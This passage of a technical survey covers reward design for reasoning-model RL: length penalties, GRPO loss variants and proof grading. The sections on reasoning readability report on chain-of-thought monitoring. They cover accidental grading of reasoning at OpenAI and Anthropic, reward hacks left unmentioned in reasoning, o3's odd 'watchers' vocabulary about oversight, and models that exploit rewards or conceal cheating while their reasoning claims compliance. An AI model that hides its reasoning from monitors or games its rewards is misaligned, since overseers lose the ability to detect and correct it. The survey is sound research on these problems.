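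When the task score is only ever 0 or 1, multiplying and gating are equivalent, as Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, prove. They differ when scores are graded, as with a reward model that judges chat responses. A gate then needs a cut-off. Every cut-off that Li, Lou and colleagues tried scored below plain GRPO and produced overly short responses. Their own reward multiplies instead:

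*reward* = *task score* / (1 + α × *length* / *mean length of the group*)

With α at 0.33, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.75, one twice as long gets 0.60, and a wrong answer of any length gets 0. A distilled 7B model trained this way scored 60.1% on AIME 2024 with 7,923 tokens, while GRPO scored 57.1% with 11,079. For chat, Li, Lou and colleagues used a much smaller α, and Qwen3-8B scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard with 1,178 tokens, while GRPO scored 90.6 with 2,343. Multiplication doesn't help when every answer in a group is correct, so they discard those groups.

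Many developers combine the rules. *StructReward* (2026), on reasoning about images, adds 0.10 for format and 0.25 for a correct answer, and rewards good intermediate steps only if the answer is correct. The format reward is not gated, so a group in which every answer is wrong can still reinforce format alone. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that transcribes document pages, multiplies its content scores by a factor that falls when the output is much too long or too short. It has no separate penalty for short output, because such a penalty can give an empty page a higher reward than half a page.

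When a question is so hard that no rollout in a group is correct, a gated reward is 0 for every rollout and the model learns nothing. This is desirable for a length reward, since there is no correct answer to shorten, but it can prevent the model from learning to write tags. If the checker reads only tagged answers and the model never writes tags, no answer counts as correct, so the model never receives a tag bonus that depends on correctness. A prerequisite such as tagging needs its own ungated reward, or the model has to learn it before reinforcement learning begins.

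*Decomposer* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) trained models to turn musical notes into short programs that play them. It used GDPO with a weight of 1 for matching the music and 0.5 for readable code, and replaced both rewards with a penalty if the program failed to run. Before training, only 19% of Qwen3-8B's programs ran on the synthetic test set. Reinforcement learning from that point got stuck on short lists of notes that ran but captured almost none of the music. After fine-tuning on example programs, 62% ran, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 99% and greatly improved the match with the music.

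### A length baseline from correct answers

Gating lets only correct answers earn a length reward, but *GDPO* standardises that reward over all rollouts, so wrong answers enter the group average as zeros. In February 2026, *Think Dense, Not Long* proposed comparing a correct answer's length only with the lengths of other correct answers.

The argument starts from the paper's penalty on correct answers only, 1 − γ × *length*. If a share *p* of the group is correct, subtracting the group mean leaves a correct answer with

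*advantage* = (1 − *p*) − γ × (*length* − *p* × *mean length of correct answers*)

If a quarter of the answers are correct and the correct ones average 4,000 tokens, the formula compares each correct answer with a baseline of 1,000 tokens. *Think Dense, Not Long* calls this dilution and says it causes excessive penalties.

The effect is smaller than it sounds. For a correct answer of average length, the formula simplifies to (1 − *p*) × (1 − γ × *length*). With γ at 0.00005, this gives 0.60, compared with 0.75 for a pure outcome reward. GRPO then largely undoes this reduction by dividing by a standard deviation that has shrunk by about the same factor. The dilution also leaves the difference between a short and a long correct answer unchanged before the division.

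The proposed method computes one advantage for accuracy over the whole group and another for length over the correct answers only. It multiplies the length advantage by the share of correct answers, so it rewards short answers less on hard questions. The table gives average accuracy and token counts on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Correctness alone | GRPO with a length penalty | Separate length baseline |
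|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.1 / 6,061 | 64.6 / 4,747 | 68.5 / 4,908 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 72.5 / 4,182 | 68.3 / 2,981 | 72.2 / 3,095 |

The method saved nearly as many tokens as the ordinary penalty with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the comparison changes both the penalty and the training algorithm. The method uses RLOO, while the ordinary penalty uses GRPO, whose division by the standard deviation is a likely cause of the ordinary penalty's loss of accuracy.

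The new method divides the length term separately, by the spread of the correct answers' lengths, so when those lengths barely differ, a difference of a few tokens can count as much as a large one. Li, Lou and colleagues tested an earlier reward of this kind. After 800 steps, the model scored 60.5% on MATH-500, compared with 87.2% for GRPO, although its AIME score was unaffected. GDPO would have the same weakness with a per-token penalty, but NVIDIA tested it only with a fixed limit, where a few tokens rarely matter.

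### Weights that change during training

A developer rarely knows in advance how much accuracy a given weight will cost. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) lets the developer set a minimum accuracy instead and makes the responses as short as possible above it. The weight on accuracy, called a Lagrange multiplier, then adjusts itself. The standard rule is

*new weight* = max(0, *old weight* + *step size* × (*minimum accuracy* − *current accuracy*))

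If the minimum is 80% and the model is at 76%, the weight on accuracy rises. Once the model is above the minimum, the weight falls and the token budget shrinks.

*Leash* (2025) and *LACONIC* (2026) constrain length instead of accuracy. They set a target for average length and raise the length penalty while responses exceed it. This suits a developer with a fixed computing budget, but if the target is too tight, the rule doesn't limit the loss of accuracy as a required minimum would, at least on average.

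Under GRPO, lowering an adjustable length weight has no effect in groups where every answer is correct. A fading tool-call reward has the same problem. GDPO avoids this by applying the weight after standardising.

The best weights may differ between stages of training or between questions. *SAW* (2026) reports that, on the data from NVIDIA's tool-calling test, correctness levelled off quickly under GRPO while format was still changing. Its method therefore changes the weights by stage. Li, Guo and colleagues choose new weights for every group, giving less weight to rewards that overlap and more to rewards that conflict. Their method was more accurate on all nine measures than a single adjustable length weight, at nearly the same average length.

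Their rule sets the weights only from how the rewards vary together, so it can't account for which reward matters most. When two rewards both vary, it always gives them equal weight, so in the mixed group a correct untagged answer would again tie with a wrong tagged one. In the all-wrong group, only the tag reward varies, so it gets all the weight and the tagged wrong answer would again get 1.73.

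## Rewards that reach the reasoning text and their effect on its readability

Auxiliary rewards can also change how much a reader learns from the chain of thought, which no accuracy benchmark records.

Developers want the reasoning text to be an honest record because they use it to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. OpenAI's count of calculator hacking, for instance, drew partly on such monitoring. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, calls the opportunity "fragile" in its subtitle. An outcome reward trains the chain of thought to produce right answers but does not reward it for informing a reader.

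Researchers call reasoning text legible if a person can follow the wording, and faithful if it reflects what determines the answer. Its monitorability is how well a reader can use it to detect something specific, such as cheating.

A reward can come from a grader that reads the reasoning text and scores its content. Length penalties and language-consistency rewards depend only on counts of its tokens or words. A reward based only on the final output also affects the reasoning, because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage.

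Developers worry most about rewards applied directly to the reasoning text. In 2025, OpenAI found that penalising undesirable thoughts can hide them without stopping the behaviour. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, OpenAI proposed that only monitors without access to the chain of thought should influence training.

### Graders that saw the reasoning by accident

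In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken this rule. During reinforcement learning for some recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, some graders (language models that help score rollouts) could see the chain of thought. This affected less than 3.8% of training samples in the worst case. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* gives a figure of 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood, an AI safety research group, reviewed an early draft of the disclosure. OpenAI had found the problem by building a system that automatically detects such exposure and running it on past training runs.

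To look for damage, OpenAI then compared graders that saw the chain of thought with graders that did not, and found no measurable effect on the rewards. The two kinds agreed with each other about as often as two blind graders with slightly different prompts did. A score for monitorability also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

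OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought, for example to sound more confident. This training, in various amounts, did not change the properties OpenAI tested. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about deploying these models. It made a large effect unlikely, since one should have been easy to measure.

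The comparison could still have missed small effects on rare statements. Two blind graders with different prompts might disagree 3% of the time, so it can't rule out that seeing the chain of thought changed 1% of the scores. The reviewer gives the example of a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected rollouts and gets a lower reward each time. It might learn to stop mentioning them while its monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer gives roughly a 3% chance that the training suppressed something of this kind. Even then, the reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do damage, but OpenAI would have lost evidence that the model was misaligned.

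How much training such suppression takes is unknown. The review argues that OpenAI's runs are so large that even a tiny share of one could exceed the training in most published experiments. But it overstates that share tenfold, giving 0.1% of 1.5% as 1.5 in 10,000 instead of 1.5 in 100,000. With the review's rough guess of ten trillion training tokens, the correct share is about 150 million tokens, not the 1.5 billion it mentions.

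However, the review also assumes that the effect of a grader's bias shrinks in proportion to the bias, which may underestimate the effect of small biases. If OpenAI's algorithm normalises rewards within each group, as GRPO does, a small deduction for one frank sentence would have as much effect as a large one wherever the rewards would otherwise be equal.

OpenAI did not share the evidence behind some of its reassurances, and the review says the disclosure would not convince a reader who suspected selective reporting. The review also warns against focusing only on accidental grading, because models trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit its unmonitorable reasoning, which could matter more.

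Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the chain of thought in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training.

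Redwood Research suggests that reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the larger error. The chance of finding at least one exposed sample among 100 is over 99.9% at an exposure rate of 8%, and 78% at GPT-5.4 Thinking's rate of 1.5%. At 0.01% the chance is 1%, so detecting rare exposure needs an automatic check. One such check alters only the chain of thought and tests whether the reward changes.

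Google measured an effect in a small training run whose reward had access to the model's thoughts, according to the Gemini 4 Argon safety card quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without that access, the share stayed about the same. The first run was not part of any production model, but it suggests that OpenAI's finding of no clear loss more likely reflects limited exposure than the safety of such grading.

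### Does pressure to be brief make reasoning less informative?

A length penalty doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning, but it may remove sentences a monitor needs. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran the best controlled test of this in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three open models on 2,223 competition problems with ThinkPrune's token limit, L1's target length or Kimi's length score. They tested the L1 models at three budgets, for 15 settings in all.

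They measured faithfulness by how much the chain of thought helps other models predict the trained model's answers to similar questions:

*faithfulness* = (*accuracy with the reasoning* − *accuracy without it*) / (1 − *accuracy without it*)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the reasoning and 79% with it, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The table shows some of the clearest increases and decreases.

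| Model | Length reward | Reduction in length | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | L1 | about 70% | 38.4 | about 21 |
| Qwen3-4B | Kimi's length score | 75% | 32.7 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Kimi's length score | 65% | 29.8 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | ThinkPrune | 42% | 29.8 | no reduction |
| Olmo3-7B | ThinkPrune | 29% | 38.4 | no reduction |

Missing text explains only part of the loss in faithfulness. The trained models also became less consistent, often giving different answers when asked the same question again, and no explanation lets a reader predict that variation. Changes in faithfulness correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) but only weakly with changes in length (0.46).

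In one task, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes from patient records. Before training, it predicted diabetes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no diabetes for 99% of the others, and its reasoning gave glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training, at a budget of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes for about half of the prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still gave prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. Faithfulness on this task dropped from 76.7% to 11.8%.

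Monitorability was less affected. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a user's preference or a colleague's wrong opinion to the question, then checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning alone that it had changed the answer. The shortened reasoning mentioned such influences about as often as before, except under very heavy compression. This is plausible, since mentioning an influence can take a single sentence. Monitorability depended on how far training had shortened a model's reasoning relative to its original length, so a model with longer reasoning than another could still be much less monitorable.

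Each trained model is compared with itself before training, so some of the lost consistency may come from reinforcement learning on mathematics in general rather than from the length rewards.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, found a steadier decline. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers. A judge model scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contained every step needed to reach the output. The table gives the geometric mean of the two scores.

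| Benchmark | Before training | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The loss in readability is modest and was still growing when training stopped. Gating the penalty on correctness did not prevent it, which makes sense because a terse correct answer passes the gate. However, a judge that looks for every step will mark down text that skips some, so the lower scores don't establish that a monitor would miss more misbehaviour. Because the two scores are combined, we also can't tell whether the wording became stranger or the model only skipped steps.

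### Watchers, scoreboards and other odd words

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. As training went on, the model reasoned more about how a task might be graded or watched, even where the scenario mentioned neither. It also used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and more often to mean some outside source of oversight or reward. Finding these odd terms took extensive manual review, and a monitor that searched for "reward" or "test" would have missed them.

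The growth and the shift in meaning were measured, but their cause is conjecture. OpenAI ruled out the explanation that the model mentioned grading more because it wrote more. In a scenario about falsifying logs, reasoning about grading became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant. Length penalties could still have played a role, since they could favour a short private label for a recurring idea. Testing this would take two training runs that differ only in whether they include a length penalty.

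Reasoning text may also become less readable without an auxiliary reward. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that fine-tuning on example texts limits how far a model's language can drift from human language, but rewarding only correct answers does not. They also prove that any cap on drift limits the achievable reward, and suggest that monitorability can't improve without harming performance on the hardest tasks.

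The second proof supports less than that, because its measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. If people get a question right 60% of the time, a model that gets it right 99.9% of the time has a drift of at least 2.1 from its answers alone, even if its reasoning is all in plain English. This minimum grows without limit as the model's accuracy approaches 100%. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers alone can account for the drift. They reply that, on tasks people fail, if a model wrote the wrong reasoning a person would write and then answered correctly, its words would have changed their meaning. But a model can also write correct reasoning in ordinary words.

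Sullivan and Koller compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on written solutions, using three small models and grade-school mathematics. They tested how easy the reasoning was to follow by having other models guess the final answer from part of it. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning. There was almost no difference for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes with learning something new. However, Llama and Gemma reached only 23% and 12% accuracy with reinforcement learning, so some of their reasoning may have been hard to follow because it was confused.

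### Predicting which rewards do harm

Whether a reward on the reasoning does harm may depend on whether it conflicts with the reward on the output. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite work by Kaufmann and colleagues in which reasoning became obfuscated under such a conflict. On this view, a reward for think tags should be fairly harmless, because a model can use them whatever it is thinking. A penalty for mentioning a shortcut that the output reward still encourages should do the most harm. Length penalties fall in between, because they conflict with readability only when the monitor needs sentences that the model doesn't need to reach its answer. This fits the mixed results above. The ranking is an inference, and no experiment has compared these reward terms directly.

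Even without conflict, a flawed reward on the output can make the reasoning harder to monitor. Yan and Hewitt trained three models on rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but training rewarded answers that exceeded it. The models wrote up to three times the limit while their reasoning mostly discussed staying within it. Across three tasks, a monitor flagged only 18% of the responses that exploited the reward. Few real rewards contradict the prompt so directly, but a partial-credit or tool-use bonus can also reward something the user never asked for. Adding a description of the inferred reward to the training prompts raised monitorability by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

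A reward that reaches the reasoning can also improve it. Anwar and colleagues gave their shortened model further training with

*reward* = log (*probability of the output after its own reasoning* / *average probability after each reasoning in the group*) / *output length*

Reasoning that would fit any answer receives no reward. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.4 on average, the reward is log(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69. On GPQA-Diamond, this reward recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered only 24% of the lost score.

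The formula allows the model to develop a private code, since odd words score as well as plain ones if they reliably predict the output. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how much the outputs that follow a given chain of thought may change. They tested this on a model that concealed its failures on programming tasks, where a monitor had caught 1.4% of the cheats. Without the limit, the monitor caught 54.5% but also flagged 20.1% of the responses that did not cheat. With the limit, it caught 37.4% of the cheats and flagged 3.9% of the other responses.

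Training of this kind would have to work against a wider trend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some architecture changes let models do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can also make models better at controlling what their reasoning shows. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

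## Training on the final answer alone

A developer can avoid most of these exploits by adding no auxiliary rewards. The best-known evidence for this approach is R1-Zero, whose score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any reward for the content of its reasoning. A majority vote over several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. *DeepSeek-R1* explains the choice by hypothesizing that reasoning patterns defined by people may limit what a model explores. R1-Zero learned to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek rewarded neither.

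*Open-Reasoner-Zero* dropped the format reward that R1-Zero had kept. Its developers, at Tsinghua University and the company StepFun, trained Qwen2.5 base models using PPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Each step used 64 responses to each of 128 questions. After 1,100 steps, they selected about 13,000 questions that the 32B model had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts, and trained it on those for another 100 steps.

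| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 0.5B | 1.0 | 31.0 | 12.1 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 7B | 17.9 | 81.4 | 36.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32B | 48.1 | 92.2 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |

The last row is DeepSeek's run on the same 32B base model. The two runs' AIME scores differ by a third of a problem, and the runs also used different algorithms and data. The comparison therefore suggests that leaving out the format reward did no visible harm, but not that it helped. Open-Reasoner-Zero needed a tenth as many training steps, but each step used 8,192 responses, 16 times as many as a step of R1-Zero's training.

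The strongest recent support comes from *Ring-Zero*, in which Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter base model using rewards for correctness and format. It reached 89.1% on AIME 2024 after the first stage of training, while a 104B model trained the same way reached about 72%. The smaller model had needed a hand-designed reward to structure its reasoning and check its work, but the larger one did both without it. This suggests that auxiliary rewards make up for a lack of scale.

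Some of what these models appear to learn from outcomes was already present in their base models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that R1-Zero's base model already wrote "Aha" and "wait" while solving mathematics problems. They also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five benchmarks when given only the question, and 0.0% with R1's prompt template. A training run that starts from that template could gain 38 points just by recovering the accuracy the model had without it.

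### Other pressures on the response

Even when the reward depends only on the final answer, other parts of the training set-up influence what the model writes. The parser is one of them, because a correct answer receives no reward if it is outside the tags the parser reads.

Tang and colleagues found that small details of the required format can matter a lot. Their first format reward checked only the think tags. Responses grew rapidly while the reward stagnated, because the model added endless garbled text after its answer. The second version also required answer tags and a response that ended right after them, which stopped the garbled text.

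When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's limit on response length after 8,200 training steps, accuracy and response length both jumped. But when Tang and colleagues compared limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens on their 104B model, the higher limit nearly doubled the average response length and barely raised the reward.

Many developers also penalise the model for drifting from a reference model, though Open-Reasoner-Zero did not. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with this penalty to train a distilled 1.5B model on four olympiad problems it never solved. Every advantage was zero, so only the drift penalty affected training, and responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Fatemi and colleagues suspect that short responses incur a smaller penalty. In a large dataset, questions that the model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes doesn't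 would usually hide this effect.

### How the loss can favour long wrong answers

GRPO's usual loss averages over the tokens in each response, so the weight of each token in the update is

*token weight* = *advantage* / *response length*

Liu and colleagues show that the update should not divide by response length. The log-probability of a response is a sum with one term per token, and the update that raises the expected reward multiplies the whole sum by the advantage. Dividing by length has the same effect as giving each response a reward equal to its advantage divided by its length. A wrong answer has a negative advantage, so the longer it is, the closer this reward is to zero.

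The table shows a group with two correct and two wrong answers. The last column divides by a constant, here a maximum length of 5,000 tokens.

| Response | Advantage | Token weight, own length | Token weight, constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | 1 | 0.0020 | 0.0002 |
| Correct, 5,000 tokens | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −1 | −0.0020 | −0.0002 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −1 | −0.0002 | −0.0002 |

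With the usual division, training discourages each token of the short wrong answer ten times as strongly as each token of the long wrong one, and reinforces each token of the short correct answer ten times as strongly as each token of the long correct one. The loss therefore has an effect similar to the cosine reward's, even though the developer added no length term.

Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead of by response length, and also drops the division by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues compared it with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a reward of 1 or 0 for the answer. Responses grew longer with both methods while the reward was rising, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the benchmarks much shorter while maintaining accuracy. But the test changed both divisions at once, so it doesn't show how much of the difference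 came from the length term.

Liu and colleagues found division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, including Open-Reasoner-Zero's. The reward may therefore not be the only reason that model's responses grew longer. A survey by Wang and colleagues lists seven methods besides Dr. GRPO that don't divide by length.

Researchers disagree about how much this length bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that its effect is small under GRPO because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Correct and wrong answers therefore contribute about equally to each update, and the pull towards short correct answers roughly offsets the pull towards long wrong ones. According to the paper, the bias is more serious in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens.

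Two smaller results fit the idea that responses get longer because of wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports longer outputs from a model fine-tuned on both correct and wrong responses than from one fine-tuned only on correct ones. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers grew from an average of 281 tokens at an early checkpoint to 295 after GRPO training, while correct answers stayed at 212. That comparison used only 100 grade-school questions, so a few long answers could account for the increase.

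In Tang and colleagues' 104B model, responses grew quickly when the loss was not divided by response length and stayed flat when it was, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues' account might suggest. Tang and colleagues attribute the growth to the undivided loss, which they say gives long responses more credit, though Liu and colleagues recommend a similar loss as a cure.

The two results may be compatible. Removing the division takes away an artificial preference, but responses will still grow if longer attempts succeed more often. That is likely for a base model that starts with very short answers, and Dr. GRPO's responses also grew at first. This doesn't fully explain why Tang and colleagues' model wrote more on easy questions that it already solved at the first attempt. The model may have learned to write more on hard questions and then done the same on easy ones.

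### Does a correctness reward make reasoning longer or shorter?

Fatemi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning lengthens responses on problems the model fails and shortens them on problems it can sometimes solve. Their explanation concerns PPO, where a setting called λ controls how far back from the end of a response the credit for the final reward reaches. At the common value of 0.95, the credit shrinks by 5% with each token and adds up to about 20 tokens' worth. The average over the whole response is then roughly

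*loss* = −20 × (*reward* − *predicted reward*) / *length*

If the reward is 0.5 below the prediction, the loss is 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. Since training reduces the loss, they conclude that training favours longer failed responses. When the reward is above the prediction, the shorter response has the lower loss.

As evidence, they trained the 1.5B model with PPO on four problems it never solved. The loss fell as the responses grew. But the formula divides by length, so the loss would fall no matter why the responses grew. The value model should also learn to predict failure on such problems, which would bring the difference in the formula close to zero. Open-Reasoner-Zero's responses grew steadily with λ set to 1, a setting where this explanation doesn't apply.

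Their practical result is more convincing. They trained two distilled DeepSeek models with PPO on just eight problems from MATH. The table gives accuracy and average token count.

| Benchmark | 1.5B before | 1.5B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2 / 4,842 | 81.0 / 1,965 | 92.9 / 3,718 | 90.3 / 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5 / 12,104 | 30.0 / 6,752 | 53.3 / 10,510 | 51.7 / 6,632 |
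| AMC 2023 | 70.6 / 7,847 | 69.4 / 2,936 | 89.4 / 5,674 | 88.1 / 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6 / 2,597 | 53.1 / 821 | 50.7 / 1,093 | 58.1 / 701 |

Average length fell by 54% for the small model and 40% for the larger one, without a length penalty. Fatemi and colleagues say that accuracy held steady or improved, but this is true only of the average. All six mathematics scores fell, by 1.2 to 3.2 points, and the gain in the average came entirely from MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

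The reward also depended on format. A boxed wrong answer got −0.5 and a response without a box got −1, so running out of tokens before answering received the lowest reward. The researchers also chose checkpoints that gave short responses with reasonable accuracy.

A correctness reward can shorten reasoning much further on other tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses shrank to almost nothing under GRPO with an outcome reward, as the model learned to answer without reasoning. The paper's own method adds a length penalty and rewards for the reasoning. Without the penalty, responses grew until training became unstable.

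A correctness reward can make responses longer or shorter. They grow when longer attempts succeed more often, as with base models on hard mathematics, and shrink when the model already writes more than it needs or when reasoning barely improves accuracy. The length limit and the loss function can strengthen or reverse either tendency.

### Grading proofs

A final-answer reward can be used only on problems that have an answer to check. Open-Reasoner-Zero removed proofs from its training data because its checker could not grade them. A program can check a proof written in a formal language, but most mathematical proofs are in ordinary prose.

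Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade such proofs. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The grader, which they call the verifier, learned to list a proof's problems and then predict the score. Its reward was

*verifier reward* = *format* × (1 − |*predicted score* − *expert score*|)

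This reward also had a loophole, because a verifier grading a flawed proof could earn full reward by giving the correct low score and listing problems that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the listed problems were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores remained as accurate as before. These quality figures may overstate the improvement, because they came from the meta-verifier, which also supplied part of the reward.

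They then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. At first this model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. In the final design, it writes a proof and an assessment of that proof, and its reward is

*reward* = *format* × (0.76 × *proof score* + 0.24 × *assessment score*)

The assessment score combines how closely the model's own grade matches the verifier's with the meta-verifier's rating of the model's reasons for its grade. The table assumes that the format is correct and that the meta-verifier gives those reasons full marks.

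| Verifier's score | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A failed proof gets a higher reward if the model admits the failure. When every proof in a group fails, GRPO therefore reinforces honest assessments, much as RLCR reinforces low confidence.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. The results took a great deal of computing. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The results show that training with a reward for the quality of an argument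 can produce a model that performs at a high level, but they don't separate the effect of the assessment term from that of the proof score.

### Lucky answers, rare successes and long responses

Even a checkable answer may be right for the wrong reasons. Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and accept proofs with obvious flaws. In an example from *Ring-Zero*, the model has to find A + B in a formula from vector calculus. In its chain of thought, it writes that A and B seem to be vectors, guesses that the question doesn't account for this, and writes "I'll wing it and go with 2". If the reference answer is 2, this guess gets the same reward as a derivation.

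Training on correct answers does still improve reasoning on average, as Ye and colleagues' tests with ordinary GRPO showed.

Rare success is harder to deal with. Open-Reasoner-Zero avoided part of the problem by removing questions that a model never solved, and it also sampled more responses. At a 1% success rate, a group of 64 has a 47% chance of containing a correct answer, compared with 15% for a group of 16. The larger group requires four times as much sampling, and it doesn't help when the success rate is effectively zero, as on the Manufactoria puzzles that required partial credit first.

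Tang and colleagues measured how much outcome training expands the range of problems a model can solve. The share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off. Accuracy in a single attempt kept improving, so later training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

The remaining problem is response length, since an outcome reward doesn't favour the shorter of two correct responses. Tang and colleagues dealt with this mostly outside the reward. After the first stage, they collected the shortest correct response to each question, had the model cut redundant parts, and retrained the base model on the results. In the last stage, they sorted questions into three levels of difficulty, each with its own length limit and prompt. On AIME 2026, the high setting scored 91.4% with about 20,800 tokens per response, the medium setting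 scored 90.8% with 8,100, and the low setting scored 68.8% with 2,400. The model had scored 92.5% before this stage, so learning three lengths at once lowered its score by about a point even at the high setting.

### What recent developers add

Other developers penalize length in the reward itself. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) combines a task reward with a linear penalty, like DAPO's, on responses near the maximum length. The penalty is weaker on hard problems so that the model can reason longer. Its strength is fixed for wrong answers, and truncated responses always get the full penalty. The task rewards are all-or-nothing. For example, a program earns the reward only if it passes its tests, and a function call only if it has exactly the right name and a valid set of arguments.

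*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses a token penalty to offer many levels of reasoning effort in one model. The penalty per token falls exponentially as the requested effort rises. In a simplified model of the trade-off, each step up in effort therefore adds about the same number of tokens to the preferred length. The paper lists several reasons why real lengths may differ. One is that training normalises rewards within subgroups, which changes how strongly the penalty acts.

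DeepSeek had already given customers a choice between shorter and longer outputs. In its release note for V3.2, DeepSeek (2025) describes the standard model as balancing reasoning against length, and V3.2-Speciale as pushing reasoning as far as possible while using more tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that Speciale surpassed GPT-5, while the standard model performed about as well as GPT-5. A correctness reward can't determine which of the two models a customer should prefer.

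### What would count as evidence

Developers who train on correctness alone judge an auxiliary reward by whether it raises accuracy. High scores from runs without an auxiliary reward are weak evidence about whether it would help, because they don't show what the same run would have scored with one. A better test is to train the same model on the same data with and without the auxiliary reward. PURE came close to this by comparing training on checked answers alone with training on step scores plus a tenth of the checked answers.

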